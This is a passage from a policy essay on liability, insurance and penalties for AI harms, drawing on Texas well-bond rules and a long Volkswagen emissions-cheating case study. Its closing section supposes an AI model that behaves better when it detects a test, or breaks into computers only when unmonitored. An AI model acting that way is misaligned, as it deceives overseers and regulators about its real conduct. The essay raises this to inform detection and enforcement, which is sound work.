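De Chiara and colleagues model this choice. A doctor chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one, and an AI recommends one of them. If the AI's information is sound, its recommendation is right. If it has hallucinated, the recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The doctor can pay to check for a hallucination but may miss it. The developer can pay to make the AI more accurate, but doctors can't see whether it has done so.

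The values behind one of the paper's graphs, in thousands of dollars, show what happens. The risky treatment earns the doctor $4,000. It has a 30% chance of being wrong for the patient, in which case it does $20,000 of harm and costs the doctor $4,000 in reputation. A check costs $200 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Suppose the AI is sound 80% of the time and recommends the risky treatment. The chance that the treatment is wrong is then 4.5%:

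| Who pays for the harm | Doctor's expected gain without a check | Doctor's expected gain with a check | What the doctor does | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | $2,909 | $3,097 | Checks | 0.9% |
| Developer | $3,818 | $3,279 | Does not check | 4.5% |

If the doctor is liable, she checks the AI, but the developer has no reason to improve it, because it pays for none of the harm and can't charge more for accuracy that its customers can't see. Making the developer liable leads it to invest in accuracy, but the doctor then stops checking. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the operator liable can be better only when it leads to worthwhile checks. In this example, once the AI is sound more than about 89% of the time, the doctor no longer checks even if she is liable. The developer should then pay, because nobody else has a reason to make the system safer. The right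 rule may change as the technology improves.

A compromise would make the developer liable if the doctor checked the AI's output, and the doctor liable if she didn't. This encourages too much checking, since doctors may check only to avoid liability. Once the AI is accurate enough that doctors stop checking, the developer again pays nothing and has no reason to improve it. Courts would also need proof of whether each doctor checked. Better checking can also make the AI worse, because a developer that expects doctors to catch the AI's mistakes saves less by preventing them.

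The model has only one doctor, and the case for making the developer pay is stronger when many doctors use the same policy. If 10,000 doctors each spend $200 to check for the same fault, they spend $2 million in total and some will miss it. A $500,000 repair by the developer would remove it for everyone. An operator should pay when it causes the problem itself, for example by ignoring a warning or continuing to use a version the developer has replaced.

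Developers sometimes accept liability voluntarily. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if copyright owners sued them over material generated by its AI software. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise encourages customers to use the product and commits Microsoft to avoiding infringements. They also find that if everyone could observe an AI's accuracy, making the operator liable would work well, because operators would pay more for a safer system and the developer would profit from building one. Published violation rates could therefore partly replace developer liability, provided they measured the mistakes operators would have to pay for.

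## When the developer cannot pay

Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm only up to what it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a system that has a 1% chance each year of doing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the company can't lose more than its $1 billion, so it expects to lose only $10 million. A $20 million test that halves the risk would save society $250 million a year but the company only $5 million, so a company that considers only its own costs won't run it.

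Economists call a company that cannot pay the damages it owes *judgment-proof*. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) summarises Shavell's 1986 model, in which people whose possible liability exceeds their assets take too little care and do too much of the risky activity. The same reasoning applies to companies.

Raising the penalty doesn't help, because a company that can't pay $50 billion can't pay $100 billion either. For the same reason, punitive damages for uninsurable risks have little effect on a small developer. The deterrence multiplier can even make a solvent company judgment-proof. A company worth $1 billion can pay for $500 million of harm. If the authorities punish only one such harm in ten, however, the right penalty is $5 billion, and the company's expected payment stops at $100 million. (A suspension needs no assets, so it still works on a company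 with nothing left to fine.)

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that the risk of bankruptcy can also encourage spending on safety, because a company would lose the unspent money if it went bankrupt. This makes safety slightly cheaper for the company than it looks. At a 1% risk of bankruptcy, the discount is one cent per dollar, which is too small to matter for rare catastrophes.

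### When every copy fails at once

Growth normally makes a company better able to pay for its accidents, because many separate risks average out. Suppose a developer with $250 million supplies a diagnostic system to 1,000 hospitals, and each hospital has a 1% chance per year of an error that costs $10 million. If the errors are independent, the developer can expect about ten a year, costing $100 million. The chance of more than 25, the most it could pay for, is below 1 in 50,000, so the developer pays for practically all the harm it does.

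Now suppose all the errors come from one fault in a shared policy. There is a 1% chance of 1,000 errors, which would cost $10 billion, and a 99% chance of none. The expected harm is still $100 million, but the developer expects to pay only $2.5 million. Adding hospitals widens this gap, since each one adds to the harm in a year when the errors occur.

Insurers face the same difficulty. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) warn in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* that if there are only a few frontier developers, many applications may suffer when a single model fails. An insurer that covers 50 companies whose products are built on that model faces something closer to one large risk than to 50 small ones.

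Whether a developer can pay also depends on when the harms occur. The school-bus fault would cause accidents one at a time, probably years apart, and the developer could repair it after the first. An agent that mishandles a particular date or software update could fail for every customer on the same morning. When the harm is hidden, as with a biased hiring program, years of claims can build up before anyone files the first.

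### Texas makes oil producers post a bond

The best evidence on judgment-proof companies comes from Texas, where thousands of small firms produce oil and gas. If a producer doesn't plug an old well with cement, the well can pollute groundwater. In 2001 and 2002 the state failed to collect about two-thirds of the penalties it imposed on producers, most often because the company had gone out of business.

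In June 2001 the legislature passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond, which the state could claim if the producer left pollution or unplugged wells behind. Until then, producers with clean records could pay $100 a year instead. Nearly all producers bought their bonds from insurers. A producer with up to ten wells could post a $25,000 bond, which cost $500 a year at a typical premium of 2%, or $3,750 at the 15% that insurers might charge a risky firm. An insurer that had to pay the state would seek repayment from the producer, so the producer still had a reason to be careful.

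Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the rule's staggered start. From March 2002, each firm had to comply when it renewed its yearly licence, and its renewal month depended on when it had first registered. To measure exits, Boomhower compared firms that renewed shortly before the rule began with firms that renewed shortly after. To measure production, he compared firms that already had bonds in a given month with firms that didn't yet need them. He also divided the firms into five groups by size.

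The rule raised the share of firms leaving the industry by about five to seven percentage points. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* puts the exit rate among the smallest fifth of producers at 28% in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. The rate among the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. Production fell by about 5% on average among the smallest four-fifths of firms, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

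Environmental damage fell much more than production did. Departing firms left 65% fewer unplugged wells per lease, and violations of water-protection rules fell by 25%. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations by large drillers hardly changed, as the theory predicts for firms that could always have paid.

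The results on exit are more reliable than those on pollution. The pollution results mostly compare the whole state before and after the law, so part of the improvement could have had another cause. When Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51%, which is still large for a rule that cost a careful small producer a few hundred dollars a year.

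A similar bond could work for robotaxi fleets or billing agents, whose harms are frequent enough for an insurer to estimate, but the discount for large operators would need to change. Texas let a producer with 1,000 wells post $250,000, or $250 per well, while a producer with ten wells had to post $2,500 per well. That discount is reasonable for wells, which seldom fail together, but not for 1,000 copies of one AI system, which can all fail at once.

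A company may also sell a risky asset to a firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that low-value wells are especially likely to pass to low-value firms, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a transfer. An AI developer could similarly sell an ageing product to a start-up with no money. The law should keep the seller liable until the buyer has posted a bond of its own.

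### When parent companies stop paying

A company can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose by putting its riskiest business into a subsidiary with few assets. The US Supreme Court made this easier in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). Some appeals courts had held a parent company liable for cleaning up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic site if the parent had controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. The Supreme Court ruled that the parent must have operated the polluting facility itself.

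Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the regions where this changed the law with plants in regions where courts had already followed a narrow rule, allowing for differences between parent companies and between chemicals. Over the next five years, toxic emissions into the ground rose by 5% to 9% at the plants whose parents had gained protection. Those plants also cut their investment in cleaner production processes by 15% to 17%. Their output and employment didn't measurably change, so they were polluting more per unit of output.

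The increase came mainly from financially weak subsidiaries, as we would expect if the parents were responding to the risk of having to pay their subsidiaries' bills. The effect was modest compared with the Texas results, perhaps because many of these subsidiaries could still pay for their own clean-ups.

The older, broader test would suit AI well. A parent that can order its robotaxi subsidiary to delay a release or fund more testing should be liable when the subsidiary can't pay. Extending this liability to every shareholder is harder to justify. Akey and Appel note that limited liability lets people invest in many companies without having to monitor each one, a benefit that matters much less when one company owns another. A venture investor with a large stake and a board seat falls between the two, and it seems fairest to make liability depend on control over safety decisions.

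### What insurers cover in 2026

In January 2026, American insurers got standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage. Insurers had asked for the wording, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. By July, more of them were applying to state regulators to use it, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026) reports that regulators have approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI, including those from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers.

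An insurer with permission to use an exclusion might not put it in every policy. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a split market in which many policies don't mention AI. Courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour. Trout found in late 2025 that brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far. Jones Day (2026) also thinks cyber or property insurance may cover some of these losses, such as the cost of business interruption.

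Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that this protection is shrinking, and that by November the exclusions were also spreading through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes and matter more to a software developer. In Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026), Erin Kenneally says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. Her company aims to help insurers price AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the claim, but the regulatory filings support it.

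Catastrophes were largely uninsured already. Trout expects almost every policy to exclude war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, and to limit what the insurer pays per claim. This limit is a particular problem for shared policies. In one of Trout's examples, a data breach leads to 50 lawsuits under a policy that pays at most $5 million per claim. Because all 50 result from one error, the insurer owes $5 million in total. If one fault in 10,000 copies also counts as one error, the victims would share a single payment.

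Even a leading developer can't count on insurance to cover its full liability. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 IPO filing that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can pay (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance also did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

### Making others pay the rest

The company worth $1 billion would not spend $20 million to halve its 1% risk of doing $50 billion of harm. Its decision can change if somebody else has to pay part of the bill:

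| Who else pays | What the company saves by halving the risk | Does it run the $20 million test? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $5 million | No |
| Investors, up to another $1 billion | $10 million, including the investors' saving | No |
| An insurer, up to $20 billion, if the premium reflects the test | About $104 million | Yes |
| An insurer, up to $20 billion, if the premium ignores the test | About $4 million | No |
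| A parent company that can pay everything | $250 million, including the parent's saving | Yes |
| Rival developers, who owe the unpaid $49 billion | $5 million, while the rivals save $245 million | Only if the rivals pay for it or insist on it |

Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, $20 billion of cover for a 1% risk costs $200 million a year. If the insurer can verify the test, the premium drops to $100 million. If it can't, the premium stays the same, and the company has slightly less reason to test than it would without insurance, because paying the premium leaves it with fewer assets to lose. Compulsory insurance therefore makes AI safer only if insurers inspect the systems they cover. Otherwise it works like a tax, which may close some companies whose services aren't worth the risk but won't make the others more careful.

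Inspection is cheaper when copies of a system share a policy, because an insurer that tests one version learns about every copy. But it has to repeat the test after each significant release. Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes helped customers avoid liability by hiding information, and an AI insurer might advise a developer not to write down the faults it finds. The law should make access to the logs a condition of any compulsory insurance policy.

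Trout expects insurance to improve safety most where the risk is a rare catastrophe that would hurt outsiders rather than customers. Trout would make insurance mandatory only for catastrophes, preferably from one specialised insurer that the major developers own together. Under this proposal, the law would bar a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary that covers only its parent, because that would not spread the risk. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

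Under the Price-Anderson Act, American nuclear plant operators buy about $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to roughly $166 million per reactor to an industry pool. This brings the total to about $16 billion, and the operators owe nothing beyond that.

The reactor pool is a poor model for AI. It includes more than 90 reactors, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. If eight developers contributed $1 billion each, they would raise just $8 billion, and the payment could ruin the smallest of them. AI developers also use similar methods and may discover the same fault in several models at once. Members would then have to contribute to the pool while they needed the money themselves.

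*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) proposes a pool without a fixed cap. If one frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the others pay the rest in proportion to their own riskiness, estimated from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. The company in the example still has only $1 billion to lose, but its rivals would save $245 million a year if it ran the $20 million test, so they would be willing to pay for the test together.

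Each developer would prefer that a rival paid. They would also need to see one another's test results, which competitors normally keep secret, and a large developer could use its safety concerns to slow down a smaller one. Friedman suggests an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate, but this would make it easier for large developers to hold back smaller ones unless a regulator supervised them. The formula also ignores how often each model breaks the law, so two developers with equally large models and equal revenue would owe the same even if one model broke it ten times as often. Where a regulator has measured violation rates, they would be a better basis for what each developer owes.

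### Large companies, start-ups and open-weight models

Few of these remedies are necessary for the largest companies. Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion, while Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. Fines and damages can deter them over a very wide range of harm, as long as they can't shift liability to a subsidiary. Nobody can pay for harm above that range. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and governments have to rely on preventing harm of that size.

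A start-up may be judgment-proof even if investors value it at billions, because its assets are largely know-how, which creditors can't easily sell after a bankruptcy, and staff, who can leave for a competitor. Bonds and compulsory insurance suit start-ups best, particularly if the required amount rises with the system's use, so that a small trial remains affordable.

The Texas rule drove out small firms, and a similar rule for AI probably would too. That was mostly a gain in Texas, where the firms that left tended to have poor records. But a new AI company has no record, so an insurer may charge it a high premium even if its system is safer than the market leader's. Published test results would help the company get a fair price.

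Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. The developer may be a university, or a foreign company with no assets that a local court can reach. People can also keep using downloaded copies if the developer goes bankrupt. A yearly insurance policy could lapse while the risk continued, so the developer would have to post a bond before release that lasts for years. This requirement should apply only to models capable of serious harm, because otherwise it would stop researchers from sharing small and fairly harmless ones.

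Companies that run an open-weight model for paying customers have revenue and logs, so the law can require them to carry insurance. People who run it on their own computers may have no money to pay damages, and some won't care about being liable. Weil and colleagues observe that the prospect of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter a terrorist group. Once such a group has downloaded the model, no bond or insurance policy gives it a reason to be careful, so any financial pressure has to fall on the developer before release.

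## Volkswagen: every sanction applied to one piece of software

Few AI developers could pay for a catastrophe, but Volkswagen could pay for the harm its cars did, and the authorities imposed almost every kind of penalty the law allows. From 2008 to 2015 the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised emissions tests. The cars met the legal limits during a test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, which form smog and fine soot, on the road. Because about 590,000 American cars had such software, the case is the closest precedent for punishing a policy-level violation.

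### A car that recognised the laboratory

American emissions tests ran cars on rollers through published sequences of speeds, which software could recognise. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter American limits in 2006. They concluded that they couldn't meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would want. Some people objected to cheating the tests, but Jens Hadler, the head of engine development, let the project go ahead.

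Around 2012, parts in some cars began to fail, and engineers suspected that the test mode was straining the exhaust system. They explained the software to two managers, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. In 2014 the engineers changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test, partly from the angle of the steering wheel. Volkswagen applied this change to cars already on the road and told regulators and customers that it would improve durability and emissions.

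West Virginia University found the discrepancy in road tests commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, and published the results in March 2014. Two Volkswagen models, a Jetta and a Passat, emitted far more pollution on the road than in the laboratory. For the next 18 months, Volkswagen employees gave regulators false technical explanations. A voluntary recall in December 2014 didn't solve the problem, and regulators then refused to approve the 2016 diesel models. Volkswagen admitted the cheating only after that refusal, according to Barrett, Speth and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health*.

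### What the United States charged

Volkswagen stopped selling the affected new diesels in the autumn of 2015. The main payments followed over the next two years. The civil sums and dates come from the EPA's *Volkswagen Clean Air Act Civil Settlement*, except for the $50 million penalty, which the U.S. Department of Justice announced:

| Sanction | Amount | Court date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
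| Buybacks, repairs and compensation for 2.0-litre cars | Up to $10.033 billion | 25 October 2016 | Compensates buyers and removes or repairs cars |
| Trust to replace other dirty diesel engines | $2.7 billion, then $225 million | 25 October 2016 and 17 May 2017 | Offsets the pollution |
| Investment in electric-car charging and promotion | $2 billion | 25 October 2016 | Makes up for false "clean diesel" marketing |
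| Civil penalty for pollution and customs violations | $1.45 billion | 13 April 2017 | Punishes |
| Civil penalty under a financial-fraud law | $50 million | Announced 11 January 2017 | Punishes |
| Criminal fine | $2.8 billion | 21 April 2017 | Punishes |

The criminal sentence also included three years of probation and an independent monitor.

Buyers received more than $9.5 billion from Volkswagen, according to *Federal Trade Commission's Final Status Report on Consumer Compensation* (2020). The payments covered the cars' full retail value and losses such as sales tax and the time spent shopping for a replacement. Of the owners and lessees who had the choice and completed a claim, 86.2% returned the car instead of having it repaired. For most cars, Volkswagen offered $5,100 to $10,000 on top of the car's value (Carrier Management (2020)). Volkswagen lost less than it paid buyers, because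 it could resell returned cars after an approved repair.

The trust, the investment and the penalties cost Volkswagen about $18.7 billion in the United States. Only $4.3 billion of that, or 23%, was punishment, which works out to about $7,300 for each of the 590,000 cars.

The settlement also set a penalty for recalling too few cars. Volkswagen had to repair or remove 85% of the 2.0-litre cars by June 2019 or pay $85 million for each percentage point it fell short. One point was about 4,750 cars, so the penalty would have been nearly $18,000 for each car below the target. The FTC reports that Volkswagen and Porsche made payments on more than 88% of their affected diesels. A similar penalty would suit an AI developer that has to update copies of its system on customers' machines.

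### German fines and German managers

In June 2018 German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion. They fined its subsidiary Audi €800 million that October and another subsidiary, Porsche, €535 million in May 2019. Only €14 million of the combined €2.3 billion was punishment, because German law capped that part of a company's fine. The rest only took away the companies' gains, which is too little to deter a company with a good chance of escaping punishment.

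Volkswagen's €1 billion fine covered 10.7 million cars worldwide, or about €93 each. Yet the pollution did more damage in Europe, where diesels were common. *Public health impacts of excess NOx emissions from Volkswagen* (Chossière et al., 2017) estimated that the excess emissions from the group's cars in Germany during the sales period caused 1,200 early deaths across Europe, at a cost of €1.9 billion. About 60% of that cost arose outside Germany, and a German penalty based on harm to Germans would have left it out.

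American prosecutors charged six executives and employees in January 2017, but only Oliver Schmidt was in custody. Federal agents had arrested him in Miami four days earlier. Schmidt, who had run the company's environmental office in Michigan, received seven years in prison and a $400,000 fine. James Liang, an engineer who had already pleaded guilty to helping develop the software, received 40 months and a $200,000 fine. Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States, so the more senior suspects could avoid an American trial by staying there.

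On 26 May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers. Hadler was sentenced to four and a half years, and Hanno Jelden, another senior engineer, to two years and seven months (Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025)). The other two received suspended sentences of 15 and 10 months (Euronews' *German court convicts four ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal* (2025)). Another trial, of six former executives and employees, opened in November 2026 (dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026)). Hadler had taken charge of engine development 18 years before his conviction. Managers deciding whether to cheat are unlikely to worry much about a verdict two decades away.

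Volkswagen also shielded some of its leaders at its shareholders' expense. German prosecutors had accused its chairman and chief executive of informing investors too late. Business Insurance's *US consumers received $9.8B in VW diesel settlements* reported that a court ended the case in 2020 after the company agreed to pay €9 million.

Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, agreed in 2021 to pay Volkswagen €4.1 million, although the damage attributed to him was about €300 million. In October 2026 a court in Celle voided the shareholders' approval of that deal (MOZ, *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef*, 2026).

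### Did Volkswagen pay for the harm?

Barrett and colleagues estimated the harm from 482,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines. They combined road measurements from the two tested models with an estimate of how far the whole fleet had driven. They then used a model of air chemistry to estimate how much extra soot and ozone people had breathed, and took the added risk of death from medical studies. They estimated that emissions up to the end of 2015 would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States, with a range of 10 to 150, at a cost of $450 million. If the cars had stayed on the road unrepaired, the total cost would have been about $1.4 billion, or roughly $2,800 per car.

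At $2,800 of harm each, 590,000 cars would do $1.65 billion of harm. Dividing the harm by the chance of punishment gives the right penalty, so $4.3 billion was right if Volkswagen had a 38% chance of being caught. At a 10% chance, the right penalty would have been $16.5 billion. This calculation slightly overstates the penalty needed, since discovery also ended much of the pollution.

The damage went beyond deaths. *The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health* (Alexander and Schwandt, 2019) compares the spread of cheating diesels across counties with birth records. It estimates that 607,781 such cars, including some made by Fiat Chrysler, led to 38,611 additional babies with low birth weight. Petrol versions of the same models, which similar people bought, had no such effect, so the result is less likely to merely reflect who lived in those counties.

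The next table adds two invented prices, $100,000 for each of these births and $7,500 for each buyer's loss. It shows the chance of discovery at which Volkswagen's payments would have equalled the harm it could expect to cause:

| Harm counted | Total harm | Payments counted | Total payments | Break-even chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early deaths | $1.65 billion | Penalties | $4.3 billion | 38% |
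| Early deaths | $1.65 billion | Penalties and pollution trust | $7.2 billion | 23% |
| Deaths and low-weight births | $5.5 billion | Penalties and pollution trust | $7.2 billion | 76% |
| Deaths, births and buyers' losses | $9.9 billion | Penalties, trust and compensation above the cars' value | $11.7 billion | 85% |

The software escaped detection for more than five years, until outsiders drove a few cars fitted with portable emissions-testing equipment. In 2008, the chance of discovery very likely looked far lower than 76%. If the births cost even half as much as the table assumes, the American payments were probably too small, even though they were among the largest any carmaker has made.

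Volkswagen paid a civil penalty of about $2,500 per car, less than the law allowed. Barrett and colleagues put the maximum civil fines at $41,250 per car, or about $20 billion for the 2.0-litre models alone. Unlike the maximum under American car-safety law, the maximum under the Clean Air Act kept rising after the 5,000th vehicle.

### Which sanction changed which decision

A penalty can deter only people who expect it. In 2016, defending itself against shareholders, Volkswagen said that the largest earlier American fine of this kind had been $100 million, or at most $91 per car. Hyundai and Kia had paid it in 2014 for misstating fuel economy and greenhouse-gas emissions. At that rate, Volkswagen's managers could have expected to pay about $54 million. In 1974, Volkswagen itself had paid only $120,000, or about $5 per car, over devices that switched off pollution controls on about 25,000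 cars.

Volkswagen confessed after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models, because it would have had no new diesels to sell if it stayed silent. The prospect of fines had not made it confess in 2012, when managers learned of the software, or in 2014, when the road tests appeared. A company that needs a new approval every year has to keep answering regulators' questions, while one that faces only a fine can wait to see whether anyone can prove the violation.

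The settlement then required Volkswagen to separate the people who tested emissions from the people who designed the vehicles, and to measure emissions on the road with portable equipment. An independent auditor checked its compliance. These duties probably did more to prevent a repetition than another billion dollars would have, because they made the same trick much easier to find.

### Several enforcers, one fleet

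The American authorities divided the case fairly well. The EPA and its partners dealt mainly with pollution, while the FTC and private lawyers dealt mainly with buyers' losses. A single payment of $1.45 billion settled the penalty claims of both the EPA and the customs service. The criminal fine was also far below the range of $17 billion to $34 billion in the federal sentencing guidelines, apparently in part because Volkswagen had already promised so much to buyers.

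Without such coordination, penalties can multiply quickly. Suppose a violation does $10 million of harm and three agencies each have an independent 30% chance of discovering it. Each agency, ignoring the others, sets a fine of $33.3 million. If one discovery leads all three to impose their fines, the company pays $100 million. The chance that at least one agency discovers the violation is about 66%, so the company expects to pay about $66 million for $10 million of harm. A single fine of about $15 million, which the agencies could share, would make the expected payment equal to the harm.

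In 2018 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to consider what a company was paying other authorities for the same misconduct. The EU has a stricter rule. Volkswagen was still contesting a €5 million Italian fine when Germany's €1 billion penalty became final. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that Italy could not keep its fine if both penalties covered identical facts, unless the authorities had coordinated their cases closely enough. The rule prevents double punishment, but it may encourage a company to settle first with the most lenient country.

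In 2020 a federal appeals court let counties in Florida and Utah sue Volkswagen over software updates it had installed after selling the cars, even though federal law blocked their claims about the original software. The court recognised that the resulting liability could be "staggering", and the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal. AI developers update their systems constantly, often in every state at once. If each county could penalise the developer for each update, the total would depend mainly on how many counties sued. A lead enforcer should set one total penalty for the harm and divide the money among the places that suffered it.

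### Other diesel makers

Most of the later settlements say little about deterrence, because a company that settled in 2020 may have started cheating in 2009. The dates of the conduct are more useful:

| Company | Vehicles or engines | Model years | Main American penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat Chrysler | About 100,000 | 2014–2016 | $305 million civil (2019), about $300 million criminal (2022) |
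| Daimler | About 250,000 | 2009–2016 | $875 million civil (2020) |
| Cummins | About 960,000 | 2013–2023 | $1.675 billion civil (2024) |
| Hino, a Toyota subsidiary | About 105,000 | 2010–2022 | More than $1.6 billion in criminal and civil settlements (2025) |

All four began before Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, so Volkswagen's punishment could not have deterred them from starting, though it could have persuaded them to stop. The last affected Fiat Chrysler and Daimler models were from the 2016 model year, but by then the authorities were testing diesels more aggressively, and Daimler gave up selling diesel cars in America. Either company may have responded more to the chance of being caught than to the size of Volkswagen's fines.

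According to the government, Cummins continued to supply engines with illegal software for Ram pickup trucks through the 2019 model year, and engines with other, undisclosed software features until 2023. Hino's engineers continued to alter or invent test data until 2019. Daimler and Cummins did not admit wrongdoing. Cummins had already settled a similar case in 1998, when it and six other engine makers together paid a penalty of $83.4 million for about 1.3 million engines, or $64 per engine. In 2024 it paid about $1,700 per engine, less than a quarter of Volkswagen's penalties per car.

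These are only the cases that came to light, and nobody knows how many companies quietly removed similar software in 2015. The problem extended far beyond Volkswagen. The ICCT linked excess nitrogen-oxide emissions from diesel vehicles of all makes to about 38,000 early deaths worldwide in 2015. Not all of that excess was illegal, since European rules allowed manufacturers to weaken pollution controls in some conditions.

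Investors and customers also punished Volkswagen, but imprecisely. Its shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days. Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues estimated in *Firms and Collective Reputation* (2023) that other German carmakers also lost about 105,000 American sales, worth $5.2 billion, because of the scandal. BMW lost customers because it was German, regardless of what its own engines did. Such losses give a company a reason to want its rivals to behave well, but little extra reason to do so itself. If one AI developer's scandal likewise drove customers away from all AI developers, even the most careful one would lose business over a fault it couldn't fix.

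### People designed this software to cheat

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to defeat a particular test. An AI model may learn to behave better when its inputs resemble a test, even if nobody asked for that behavior, and prosecutors would then have no deliberate decision to trace. The prison sentences and guilty plea in the Volkswagen case are therefore poor guides to punishing a developer for a learned fault it hasn't found.

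The 2012 meeting is a better guide for AI developers. When parts were failing, some managers learned what the cars were doing and encouraged engineers to hide it. An AI developer would be in much the same position if its engineers reported that a model broke into computers only when it detected no monitoring, and its managers kept the model in use and told regulators about its excellent test results.

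Evidence against an AI developer would be harder to collect than evidence against Volkswagen. Investigators could test the same Volkswagen on rollers and then on the road and get two clearly different emissions readings. If a model only sometimes treats a task as a test, investigators may need thousands of trials to show that its behavior changes, and the developer can argue that the test tasks differed from real ones in some innocent way. Checking random samples of the model's real work is a close equivalent of road testing. Regulators should choose those samples themselves, because Volkswagen spent 18 months supplying data that pointed to the wrong cause.
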